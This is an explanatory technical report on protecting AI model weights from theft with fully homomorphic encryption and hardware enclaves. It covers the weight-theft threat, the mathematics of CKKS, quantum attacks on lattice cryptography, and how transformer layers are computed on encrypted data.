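# Fully homomorphic encryption and hardware enclaves for protecting AI model weights

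## What it takes to run a model without exposing its weights

The weights of a neural network are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A company can encrypt its weights in storage and when sending them over a network, but its machines ordinarily have to decrypt them to run the model. Fully homomorphic encryption protects the weights during use by letting a computer calculate on them while they are still encrypted, and hardware enclaves do so by keeping the decrypted weights in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read.

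### Weights and what a thief gains from them

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. A language model splits the user's prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by large tables of numbers called weights, layer after layer. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

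Training such a model takes data, specialist knowledge and a great deal of computing power. RAND (2024), a US research institute that studied how to secure weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of that time. A thief avoids all of this, but still needs computers for inference and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and it may be possible to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without the restrictions or monitoring that its developer applies to paying customers. RAND therefore treats weight theft as a possible matter of national security as well as a commercial loss.

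RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports on models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. It interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, tampering with equipment and armed break-ins. The experts disagreed about how feasible many of the more exotic attacks are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat, because terabytes leaving a data centre are easier to notice than a short document.

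The largest developers have not solved this problem. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to stop criminal groups but not skilled state hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection has limited force because Anthropic had conceded much of the point in its August risk report. That report put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of the company's current safeguards.

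### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is stored on a disk, data in transit is moving across a network, and data in use is in a processor and its working memory while a program computes on it. Ordinary encryption works well for the first two because data can be stored or moved without being decrypted.

Inference consists largely of multiplication and addition, which don't give usable results on weights encrypted with a standard cipher such as AES. Suppose a weight is 3 and the input is 5, so the layer needs to compute 15. AES turns the 3 into a string of bits with no visible relation to it, which might be 80,417 when read as a number. Multiplying that by 5 gives 402,085, which decrypts to a meaningless value. Cryptographers design ordinary ciphers to destroy these arithmetic relations because any that survived could help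 an attacker.

The host's machines therefore decrypt the weights first. A language model generates one token at a time and uses its weights, or in some designs a subset of them, for each token. Reloading and decrypting terabytes at every step would be far too slow, so the decrypted weights stay in memory for as long as the service runs.

Encryption at rest protects the weights only if the key is also protected. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over a model owner's administrator account at a cloud company and finds the encrypted weights in storage. The attacker then edits the policy that controls who may use the decryption key and decrypts the file without touching the machines that run the model.

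### Three parties and three cases

Inference involves three parties. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, owns the weights. The user sends the prompts, and the host provides the machines that do the computing. One organisation may fill two of these roles, and who needs protecting from whom depends on how the roles are divided.

In a rented cloud, the three parties are separate. The owner either rents machines and builds its own service on them, or offers the model through a service that the cloud company runs, such as Amazon Bedrock. Either way, the weights sit on hardware that the cloud company administers, so the owner has to worry about the company's staff and anyone who has broken into its systems. The same risks apply to smaller hosts that an owner might use to run its model closer to users and reduce delays.

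When a model runs on a customer's own premises, the customer is both the user and the host. A bank or a ministry may want this arrangement so that its prompts never leave the building. The model's owner then has to give a copy of the weights to a customer who physically possesses the machine and has as much time as it likes to take it apart. Small devices raise the same problem. Kun (2026) notes in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* that sending a proprietary model to a user's device risks leaking it.

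A developer that runs its models in its own data centre is both owner and host, so it does not have to trust an outside company. But an intruder who gains administrator rights, or an employee who already has them, can read whatever the machines can read. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to keep the weights out of its own direct reach from the start of training. In this case, hiding weights from the host means hiding them from the people and software that operate the developer's own machines.

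### The 2025 judgement on homomorphic encryption

All three cases would be easier if the host could run the model without ever holding readable weights. In a June 2025 paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote that inference requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. They did not count on homomorphic encryption to change that. In a footnote, they explained that it had "not yet matured enough" for the scale and performance that AI inference requires, so the weights had to be fully decrypted. The rest of the paper describes how to decrypt them inside enclaves.

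Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer perform any computation on encrypted data (ciphertexts) without the secret key. The result is also a ciphertext, which only someone with the key can read.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the host's operating system cannot read its memory. The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement of which code the enclave is running, so a remote model owner can check the code before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

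An enclave holds the weights as plaintext (readable data) in a place that is hard to reach, whereas with FHE they never need to become plaintext on the host. FHE's protection is stronger, and it does not depend on how well a chip maker built its hardware. However, the 2025 footnote is a single sentence in a paper about something else. It gives no measurements or threshold for maturity, and it does not distinguish between encrypting the weights and encrypting the prompt. Whether its claim still holds in late 2026 depends on what FHE has to hide and how well it has to perform.

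### Hiding the prompt and hiding the weights

Most research on encrypted inference aims to protect the user. In the usual arrangement, described in *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), the user encrypts the input and sends it to a server, which runs the whole model on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted output for the user to decrypt. The server learns nothing about the prompt, but it holds the model's weights unencrypted throughout.

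Recent systems for language models also encrypt the user's data and leave the weights in plaintext. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) presents a system for Meta's Llama models whose central operation multiplies a plaintext matrix of weights by a ciphertext derived from the user's prompt. Google's HEIR, a compiler that converts existing models to work on encrypted inputs, has the same purpose. Kun lists four demonstrations, including a credit card fraud detector and a program that listens for spoken trigger words, and in all four the secret is the user's data.

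This kind of FHE can protect weights from the user. A company that would otherwise have to send its model to the user's device to protect the user's privacy can keep the model on its own server instead. But the weights are no safer from the host, and the host (or whoever has broken into it) is the danger in all three cases above. News of a language model running under FHE is therefore usually not evidence about whether FHE can stop weight theft.

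Plaintext-weight FHE encrypts only the prompt, so the host can read the weights. In encrypted-weight FHE, the host holds the weights only as ciphertexts. Enclaves can protect the prompt, the weights, or both, depending on what the parties encrypt before sending it to the enclave.

| Way of running the model | Can the host read the prompt? | Can the host read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | Yes | Yes |
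| Plaintext-weight FHE | No | Yes |
| Encrypted-weight FHE | No, if the prompt is encrypted too | No |
| Enclave holding both prompt and weights | Not unless someone breaks the enclave | Not unless someone breaks the enclave |

### What "mature enough" would require

Speed is the most obvious requirement. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20 systems that run language models under FHE and found encrypted inference roughly ten thousand times slower than ordinary inference. At that ratio, a reply that normally takes one second would take nearly three hours. If costs rose in proportion, RAND's upper estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens would become $50. The survey concludes that FHE remains impractical for many applications in which a person waits for the answer. The required speed depends on the application, since a model that sorts documents overnight could tolerate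 more delay than a chat assistant. FHE would also have to handle larger models, because the largest in the survey has 8 billion weights and the largest commercial models are tens to hundreds of times bigger.

Memory is a separate constraint, because ciphertexts take up more room than the numbers they encrypt. The Llama system required a new multiplication method partly to keep memory use manageable, even though its weights were unencrypted. Encrypting terabytes of weights as well would require still more memory.

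An encrypted model also has to give the same answers as the original. CKKS, the FHE scheme most used for neural networks, does approximate arithmetic on long vectors of real numbers. It can only add and multiply, so engineers have to approximate a network's other functions. Al Badawi and colleagues found that careful approximations preserve high accuracy on standard tasks, from very small models up to Llama-3-8B. But only a fifth of the implementations they surveyed run a standard, unmodified model with the entire prompt encrypted. Systems that retrain the model or replace parts of it are less useful to an owner who wants to protect an expensive model that is already trained.

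Key handling gets less attention than speed, but it may decide whether a design makes sense. Someone has to hold the secret key that decrypts the model's answer. In plaintext-weight FHE, the user holds it. This is safe because the key decrypts only the user's own prompt and answer. In the simplest form of encrypted-weight FHE, the same key decrypts both the answer and the weights. A customer who runs the model on its own premises already has the encrypted weights, so giving that customer the key would give away the model. The owner would have to keep the key and decrypt every answer, or divide the key among several parties.

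The encryption also has to last, because thieves can take encrypted weights now and store them until somebody finds a way to decrypt them, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn. Under encrypted-weight FHE, the host has the ciphertexts from the first day. The secrecy of CKKS depends on the presumed difficulty of ring-LWE, a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Such presumptions sometimes fail, even for highly regarded work. Many cryptographers consider Craig Gentry's 2009 paper introducing an FHE system a breakthrough, but a quantum computer could efficiently attack that system if it used the standard choice of algebraic structure, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2026).

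A newer result, a quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026, comes closer to the schemes in use. It attacks some versions of ring-LWE. Its running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the degree of the lattice's structure, a measure of its size. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined what this means for the US government's new encryption standards, which rest on related problems. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack requires vastly more resources than earlier attacks that were already infeasible, though the panel expects improvements. The standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024, and *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack gains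 its advantage only at extremely large degrees. CKKS typically uses degrees in the tens of thousands, so the panel's assurance about the standards does not automatically apply to FHE. The panel published no estimate of the resources the attack would need there.

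## How fully homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted numbers

Unlike AES, homomorphic schemes preserve the arithmetic relations between the numbers they encrypt. They hide each number by adding a large, random-looking mask. When someone adds two ciphertexts, their masks add too, so the holder of the secret key can subtract the combined mask at the end. Each ciphertext also contains a small random error, called noise, without which an attacker could work out the key. The noise grows during the computation, and much of FHE's extra computation goes toward controlling it.

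### Learning with errors, in three-digit numbers

The masks come from a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. A toy version uses arithmetic that keeps only the last three digits of every result, so 1,090 becomes 90. Cryptographers call this arithmetic modulo 1,000, where 1,000 is the modulus.

Suppose the secret key is the pair 3 and 8, and the user wants to encrypt the number 2. The user picks two random numbers, say 417 and 256, and computes 3 × 417 + 8 × 256 = 3,299. The last three digits, 299, are the mask. The user then multiplies the message by 100 to leave room for noise, which gives 200, and adds a noise of 4 and the mask to get 503. The ciphertext consists of the two random numbers and this masked value. The user can encrypt 5 the same way, with the random numbers 630 and 149 and a noise of 5.

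| | First random number | Second random number | Masked value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of 2 | 417 | 256 | 503 |
| Encryption of 5 | 630 | 149 | 587 |
| Sum of the two, modulo 1,000 | 47 | 405 | 90 |

Anyone can compute the bottom row without the key. To decrypt it, the key holder recomputes the mask, 3 × 47 + 8 × 405 = 3,381, or 381 modulo 1,000, and subtracts it from 90. That gives −291, or 709 modulo 1,000. The nearest hundred is 700, so the result is 7, the correct answer. The remaining 9 is the sum of the two noises.

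Multiplying a ciphertext by a known number also works. Tripling every entry in the encryption of 2 triples both the message and the noise, so the result decrypts to 612 before rounding, which is 6 with a noise of 12. Decryption fails once the noise passes 50, because the result then rounds to the wrong hundred. For instance, adding thirteen encryptions of 0 with a noise of 4 each gives 52, which rounds to 100 and decrypts to 1 instead of 0.

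Without the noise, the masks would be easy to remove. An attacker who knew the messages behind two noiseless ciphertexts could use school algebra to solve two equations with two unknowns and find the key. Noise makes every equation slightly wrong, and solving many of them together multiplies the errors until the answer is useless. LWE is the problem of finding the key from these noisy equations. A computer could break the toy version by trying all million possible keys, but real schemes have hundreds or thousands of unknowns.

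### Packing a vector into a polynomial

Plain LWE is wasteful because it takes hundreds of random numbers to hide one message. CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, hides thousands of numbers at once by working with polynomials instead of single numbers. Each polynomial has *N* coefficients, where *N* is a power of two. The scheme replaces Xᴺ with −1 so that products also have at most *N* coefficients.

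The first step is to encode a vector as a polynomial that takes the vector's entries as its values at certain fixed points. Adding or multiplying two polynomials also adds or multiplies their values at every point. For example, 2 + 3X has the values 5 and 8 at X = 1 and X = 2, and 1 + X has the values 2 and 3 at the same points. Their product, 2 + 5X + 3X², has the values 10 and 24, so one polynomial multiplication has carried out both 5 × 2 and 8 × 3. For its fixed points, CKKS uses complex numbers at which Xᴺ equals −1, so replacing Xᴺ with −1 leaves the values unchanged. These points come in mirrored pairs, which leaves room for *N*/2 independent entries, called slots.

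The coefficients of such a polynomial are generally not whole numbers, as the encryption requires, so CKKS multiplies them by a large scale factor, Δ, and rounds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running encrypted models on several graphics processors (GPUs). A benchmark in the paper uses typical sizes, with an *N* of 65,536, which gives 32,768 slots, and a Δ of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

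Encryption follows the toy example with polynomials in place of numbers. The secret key *s* is a polynomial with small coefficients, usually −1, 0 and 1. To encrypt an encoded message *m*, the user picks a random polynomial *a* and a small noise polynomial *e*, and computes a pair:

c₀ = a·s + m + e

c₁ = −a

The key holder decrypts by computing c₀ + c₁·s, which cancels the mask and leaves m + e. The toy scheme then rounded the noise away, but CKKS leaves it in the last digits of the answer and treats it like an ordinary rounding error. Neural networks usually tolerate such small errors. However, sharing the decrypted answers can leak information about the key, which matters when the weights are encrypted.

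### What the host can do with a ciphertext

To add two ciphertexts, the host adds their c₀ parts together and their c₁ parts together. To multiply a ciphertext by an unencrypted polynomial *p*, the host multiplies both parts by *p*, and the result decrypts to p·m + p·e. In plaintext-weight FHE, the host applies the model's weights to the encrypted prompt this way.

Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder. If (c₀, c₁) and (d₀, d₁) encrypt two messages, the product of their decryption formulas is:

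(c₀ + c₁·s)(d₀ + d₁·s) = c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)·s + c₁d₁·s²

Multiplying two ciphertexts gives three polynomials rather than two, and decrypting them requires the square of the key, s². Further multiplications would add more polynomials. To get back to two, the host uses a step called relinearisation, which relies on an evaluation key that the key holder publishes in advance. The evaluation key is an encryption of s² under s, and the host uses it to replace the s² term with an ordinary pair of polynomials. Doing this directly would multiply the evaluation key's noise by the enormous coefficients of c₁d₁. The host therefore splits c₁d₁ into pieces, works temporarily with a larger modulus, and then divides away most of the added noise. At the settings in the TurboFHE benchmark, one evaluation key takes up more than 100 megabytes. If the owner encrypts the weights as well as the prompt, this extra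 work is needed wherever the host multiplies the two.

Multiplying two encoded messages also multiplies their scale factors, whether one or both are encrypted. In decimal arithmetic, for example, if 314 stands for 3.14 and 272 for 2.72, the product is 85,408, which stands for 8.5408 at a scale of 10,000 instead of 100. Dividing by 100 and rounding restores the old scale and gives 854, or 8.54. CKKS does the same in a step called rescaling, which divides both parts of the ciphertext by roughly Δ. This keeps the numbers at a steady size and stops the error from growing exponentially.

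The host also has to add together entries in different slots, which multiplying slot by slot doesn't do. Replacing X with a suitable power of X throughout a ciphertext shifts all the entries by some number of slots. This rotation also changes the key that decrypts the ciphertext, so the host needs another evaluation key to change it back, usually a separate one for each rotation distance. To sum eight slots, the host adds the ciphertext to a copy of itself rotated by four slots, then does the same to the result with a rotation of two, and then of one. The matrix products in a language model need many rotations.

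### Why the computation runs out, and how bootstrapping restarts it

Each rescaling leaves a smaller modulus, because decryption gives the right answer only up to multiples of the modulus, and dividing a ciphertext by Δ divides those multiples too. When the modulus gets too small, the ciphertext can't be multiplied again. Each multiplication that the modulus still allows is called a level.

The TurboFHE benchmark starts with a ciphertext modulus of roughly 1,400 bits. At 40 bits per multiplication, that allows about 34 levels. A fresh ciphertext takes more than 20 megabytes, although the numbers in its slots would fit in 131 kilobytes at four bytes each. Processors can't operate on 1,400-bit numbers directly, so the software stores each coefficient as its remainders after division by dozens of smaller primes, and each rescaling removes one or more of those primes.

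The number of levels a computation needs depends on its multiplicative depth, which is the length of its longest chain of successive multiplications, and not on the total number of multiplications. Computing x⁸ by multiplying by x seven times in a row takes seven levels, but squaring three times takes only three. Programmers can reduce the number of levels by rearranging formulas in this way, but a deep neural network still needs more levels than any practical modulus provides.

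Bootstrapping restores the levels. The idea, which comes from Gentry's 2009 work, is to carry out the decryption procedure itself on encrypted data, so that the host ends up with a fresh ciphertext of the same message and never sees the message or the key. CKKS does this in a few steps:

1. The host takes a ciphertext whose modulus has shrunk to some small value *q* and treats it as if it had the original large modulus. It now decrypts to the message plus unknown multiples of *q*.
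2. The host moves the polynomial's coefficients into the slots, where it can operate on each one.
3. It removes the multiples of *q* with a function that repeats every *q*, usually an approximation of a sine wave. If *q* is 1,000 and a slot holds 3,012, then (1,000/2π) × sin(2π × 3.012) is about 11.99, which is close to the correct value of 12.
4. It moves the results back from the slots into the coefficients.

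The host approximates the sine with a polynomial, which uses up a large share of the levels that bootstrapping has just restored and adds some error. Bootstrapping in CKKS allows further multiplications but doesn't remove the noise from the message, as it does in most other schemes.

On one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, You and colleagues measured 18.8 milliseconds for one bootstrapping operation. Their table gives 19.5 milliseconds for Cerium, a rival system, on the same type of chip, and 19.0 for their own system on a consumer RTX 5090, so about 20 milliseconds seems reliable. Adding GPUs helps only a little. Eight H100s still took 11.5 milliseconds because the chips have to exchange data whenever the software changes the set of primes. Eight RTX 4090s, which have much slower links, were no faster than one.

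If every slot is in use, 18.8 milliseconds works out to about 0.6 microseconds per number. But in those 18.8 milliseconds, the same H100 could perform about 600 billion ordinary integer operations at its rated speed. Bootstrapping is also pure overhead, since it leaves the message unchanged.

### Four decades of schemes

Cryptographers posed the problem of computing on encrypted data in 1978, within a year of the publication of RSA encryption, but for three decades they had only partial answers. A scheme must both add and multiply encrypted numbers to compute arbitrary functions. Basic RSA allows only multiplication, while the Paillier scheme of 1999 allows addition but can't multiply two encrypted numbers together.

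Gentry's scheme was the first plausible one to support unlimited addition and multiplication on encrypted data. He began with a limited scheme whose noise eventually ruined the result. He then showed that if the scheme could run its own decryption procedure and at least one more operation before that happened, it could refresh its ciphertexts indefinitely. An early implementation by Gentry and Shai Halevi took about 30 minutes per operation on a single bit.

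The BGV scheme of 2011 and the BFV scheme of 2012 slowed the growth of noise and packed many whole numbers into each ciphertext. They can run many shorter computations without bootstrapping. FHEW, from 2014, and its successor TFHE, from 2016, refresh the ciphertext after nearly every operation but make each refresh very fast. TFHE can also look up a value in a table during the refresh. Both schemes have little support for packing, which makes them poorly suited to the large matrix products in a language model.

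| Scheme | Published | Data | What it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentry's scheme | 2009 | Single bits | Showed that FHE was possible |
| BGV and BFV | 2011 and 2012 | Vectors of whole numbers, exact | Counting, sums and database queries |
| TFHE | 2016 | Bits or small whole numbers, exact | Comparisons and table lookups |
| CKKS | 2017 | Vectors of real numbers, approximate | Statistics and neural networks |

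CKKS suits neural networks because rescaling takes little computation and because these networks mostly multiply and add long lists of real numbers. It handles comparisons less well than TFHE does. A comparison such as "is this number greater than zero?" has no exact formula in additions and multiplications, so CKKS can only approximate it.

### Ring-LWE and the choice of parameters

The polynomial version of LWE is called ring-LWE. An attacker sees pairs of polynomials, *a* and a·s + e, and has to find *s*, or at least distinguish such pairs from random ones. Each pair amounts to *N* ordinary LWE equations that all use the same *N* coefficients, shifted and with some signs changed. With an *N* of 65,536, ring-LWE needs 65,536 random numbers, while a plain LWE system of that size would need more than 4 billion. Needing fewer random numbers makes FHE far more efficient, but reusing them creates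 a regular pattern that attackers might exploit.

Designers usually aim for 128-bit security, which means that the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The most practical attacks treat the equations as a lattice and search it for an unusually short vector. These attacks make essentially no use of the ring's structure, as Ryan notes, so designers estimate the number of steps as if the problem were plain LWE. That number rises with *N* and falls as the modulus grows relative to the noise, because the equations are then closer to exact.

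A larger modulus therefore needs a larger *N*. For 128-bit security against ordinary computers, a standard that researchers and companies agreed on in 2018 allows a modulus of up to 27 bits when *N* is 1,024 and up to 881 bits when *N* is 32,768. Doubling *N* roughly doubles the limit, which suggests about 1,760 bits for an *N* of 65,536. The TurboFHE benchmark uses 1,747 bits, just under that limit. This total includes the temporary extension of the modulus used with the evaluation keys, because those keys are also ciphertexts that an attacker can study. Adding more levels requires enlarging every polynomial, which slows every operation, and beyond some point bootstrapping takes less computing time.

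A 128-bit security estimate reflects the attacks known when it was calculated. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) describes a 2010 proposal whose 256-dimensional lattices would supposedly take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break. Many later papers each cut a few bits from such estimates, and a descendant of that proposal now uses much larger dimensions. The blog lists two more speedups from late 2025. FHE users can offset gradual losses like these by increasing *N*, but that does not protect ciphertexts that a thief has already copied.

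There is also a theoretical argument for ring-LWE. A series of proofs, which *Beyond LWE* (2026) surveys, shows that anyone who could solve random instances of ring-LWE could also find fairly short vectors in every ideal lattice, a type of lattice with the same algebraic structure. This supports ring-LWE only if such vectors are hard to find, and quantum algorithms have made progress on that problem. The cr.yp.to blog concludes that no expert today would recommend ideal lattices as a foundation for security. *Beyond LWE* agrees that these algorithms matter for the foundations, but says they don't affect concrete security because the vectors they find are still too long. Together, these points leave the case for ring-LWE resting mostly on the failure of attacks on ring-LWE itself.

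FHE also relies on an assumption that simpler lattice encryption does not need. Its evaluation keys encrypt functions of the secret key under that same key. Cryptographers generally assume that this circularity is safe, and no practical attack exploits it, but they cannot prove it safe from ring-LWE alone.

### Quantum attacks on lattices, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper describing a quantum attack on lattice problems. Communications of the ACM reported that the attack would have broken essentially all lattice-based FHE schemes but only come closer to breaking the new encryption standards. FHE was more vulnerable because it uses a much larger modulus relative to its noise. Other researchers found a flaw, and Chen withdrew the claim within days, but the episode showed that an attack could break FHE without breaking the standards.

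Daniel Simon, whose 1994 quantum algorithm inspired the best-known quantum attack on RSA, made a broader claim in August 2026. Simon's draft described a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which involves recovering a hidden number from many quantum states that each carry a little information about it. Earlier work had shown that such an algorithm would also solve important lattice problems. The consequences would have extended to FHE schemes based on LWE, according to fprox, in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*

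Simon's algorithm does not work. Reviewers found gaps in the proof within days, and on August 15 Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry published a proof that better analysis could not fix the algorithm. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), a running account on a specialist blog, explains their argument. The algorithm attaches a numerical label to each quantum state but in effect uses only about the top third of the label's digits. Without the information in the discarded digits, the answer is almost perfectly hidden, so any version of the algorithm that gives correct answers must take exponential time. The three researchers also released code that lets a computer check the proof. Simon posted a reply and a revised paper in October, and the three have not withdrawn their result.

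Anthropic's algorithm of November 2026 has not met the same fate. On the day of its release, the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result was correct, ring-LWE and its relative module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Module-LWE, the version behind the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, combines several small polynomials, and the number of polynomials is called the rank. After reading the paper, Aaronson added that the attack's running time grows slowly with the degree of the polynomials but exponentially with a power of the rank, so the effect on real systems might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

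A footnote in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's assessment gives the running time as about *n* raised to the power of log *n* times a polynomial in *k*, where *n* is the degree and *k* is the rank. The formula applies to power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which are the polynomials described above, with Xⁿ replaced by −1 and *n* a power of two. CKKS normally uses these rings, and ring-LWE is the rank-one case.

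This is less reassuring for FHE than for the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. Those standards reach higher security levels by raising the rank while keeping the degree at 256, so the attack gains little. CKKS keeps the rank at one and raises the degree, and the attack's advantage comes from a higher degree.

The formula alone isn't enough to determine how large the advantage is at CKKS's sizes. With all its constants set to one, it gives 2⁶⁴ operations at degree 256 and 2²⁵⁶ at degree 65,536. But the panel estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the constants the formula leaves out clearly matter more than the terms it includes. CKKS's larger degree should increase the number of operations needed and its lower rank should reduce it, but their combined effect is unknown.

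It is also unclear whether the result covers CKKS. The panel writes only that the algorithm applies to "some versions" of ring-LWE and module-LWE. Ryan adds that the modulus, error size and rank strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Neither discusses homomorphic encryption, whose moduli can exceed a thousand bits, compared with 12 bits for ML-KEM.

The large modulus is unlikely to protect CKKS, however. Anyone can rescale a ciphertext to a smaller modulus without the secret key, so an attacker could first reduce the modulus to a more convenient size. *Beyond LWE* describes a conversion that turns module-LWE with rank *k* and modulus *q* into ring-LWE with modulus *qᵏ*, but adds noise. An efficient attack on ring-LWE with large moduli might therefore also threaten the standards, if it could tolerate the added noise. Until cryptographers have worked through these cases, it seems prudent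 to assume that the attack applies to CKKS in theory and to treat the amount of computation it would need at those sizes as an open question.

The attack needs a large quantum computer, which doesn't exist yet. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The panel does mention separate attacks for ordinary computers on structured lattices. Their running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially, and they rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The panel doesn't estimate how much computing power those attacks would need in practice.

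The panel recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to break all of them. That is straightforward for exchanging keys but not for FHE, because the host would have to compute through every layer of encryption. The other option is plain LWE, which has no ring structure to exploit. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and the panel regards some of Anthropic's other results as evidence for the security of these lattices. FHE schemes based on plain LWE already exist, but they give up the packing that lets CKKS process 32,768 numbers in one operation.

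## How a transformer is run on encrypted data

Language models are transformers, neural networks made of many layers with the same structure but different weights. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication, which suits CKKS. The rest involves exponentials, divisions and square roots, which the host has to approximate. Nearly all published systems use plaintext-weight FHE, so the host applies readable weights to an encrypted prompt.

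### One prompt in one layer

The user's computer first splits the prompt into tokens, looks up each token's list of numbers in the model's embedding table, and encrypts the lists. In Llama-3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) report in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* that existing systems generally assume this division of labour. However, it gives the user part of the model's weights, because the embedding table is one of them. In GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, the table holds about 39 million of the 125 million weights. Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* that the host should do the lookup on encrypted tokens instead.

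The host then runs the layers, each of which has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. The host multiplies each token's list by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and the host averages the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the result by an output matrix.

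The feed-forward block processes each token separately. The host multiplies the token's list by two matrices, called gate and up, each of which widens it to 14,336 numbers. It applies a curved function called SiLU to the gate result, multiplies that by the up result, and uses a third matrix, called down, to return to 4,096 numbers. The host also adds each block's input to its output, and normalises the numbers before each block to keep their size steady.

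*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, a system that runs all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B this way. Everything computed from the prompt stays encrypted, although the host knows the prompt's length. In each layer, Themis multiplies seven plaintext weight matrices by ciphertexts. It also multiplies ciphertexts together in three steps: queries by keys, softmax fractions by values, and the gate result by the up result.

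The host bootstraps when the levels run out. The table shows where this happens in Cachemir (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a system designed for generating text one token at a time. The figures are for Llama-3-8B.

| Step | What the host computes | Levels left |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | Readable weights × ciphertext | 4 |
| Marking each token's position | Known numbers × ciphertext | 3 |
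| Scores | Ciphertext × ciphertext | 2 |
| Softmax | Approximation | 0, restored to 9 |
| Averaging the values | Ciphertext × ciphertext | 2 |
| Output matrix | Readable weights × ciphertext | 0, restored to 7 |
| Normalisation | Approximation | 6 |
| Gate and up matrices | Readable weights × ciphertext | 3 |
| SiLU | Approximation | 0, restored to 13 |
| Down matrix | Readable weights × ciphertext | 1 |
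| Normalisation for the next layer | Approximation | 0, restored to 7 |

Operations are slower on ciphertexts with more levels, so Cachemir waits until a ciphertext reaches level zero and then bootstraps it to restore only as many levels as the next steps need. The Llama-2-7B system in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* bootstraps after computing the queries, keys and values, and again after encoding the token positions. Themis bootstraps between layers and also inside the layers whose softmax takes longest.

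### Packing and the diagonal method

Because the host can only work on whole vectors, the number of operations depends on packing, the choice of which number goes in which slot. In an example from Garimella and colleagues, the encrypted vector is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the readable matrix has the rows (1, 2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8), (9, 10, 11, 12) and (13, 14, 15, 16). Their product is (30, 70, 110, 150).

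The obvious method works row by row. The host multiplies the encrypted vector by the first row to get (1, 4, 9, 16), then adds up the slots with two rotations. All four slots now hold 30, so the host multiplies by (1, 0, 0, 0) to keep one copy. Doing this for every row takes eight rotations and eight multiplications in total. It uses two levels because each row needs two multiplications in succession.

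The diagonal method splits the matrix into diagonals that wrap around at the edge. The host multiplies each diagonal by a copy of the encrypted vector, rotated to match, and adds the products.

| Diagonal of the matrix | Encrypted vector | Product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 6, 11, 16) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 12, 33, 64) |
| (2, 7, 12, 13) | (2, 3, 4, 1) | (4, 21, 48, 13) |
| (3, 8, 9, 14) | (3, 4, 1, 2) | (9, 32, 9, 28) |
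| (4, 5, 10, 15) | (4, 1, 2, 3) | (16, 5, 20, 45) |
| Sum | | (30, 70, 110, 150) |

This takes three rotations, four multiplications and one level.

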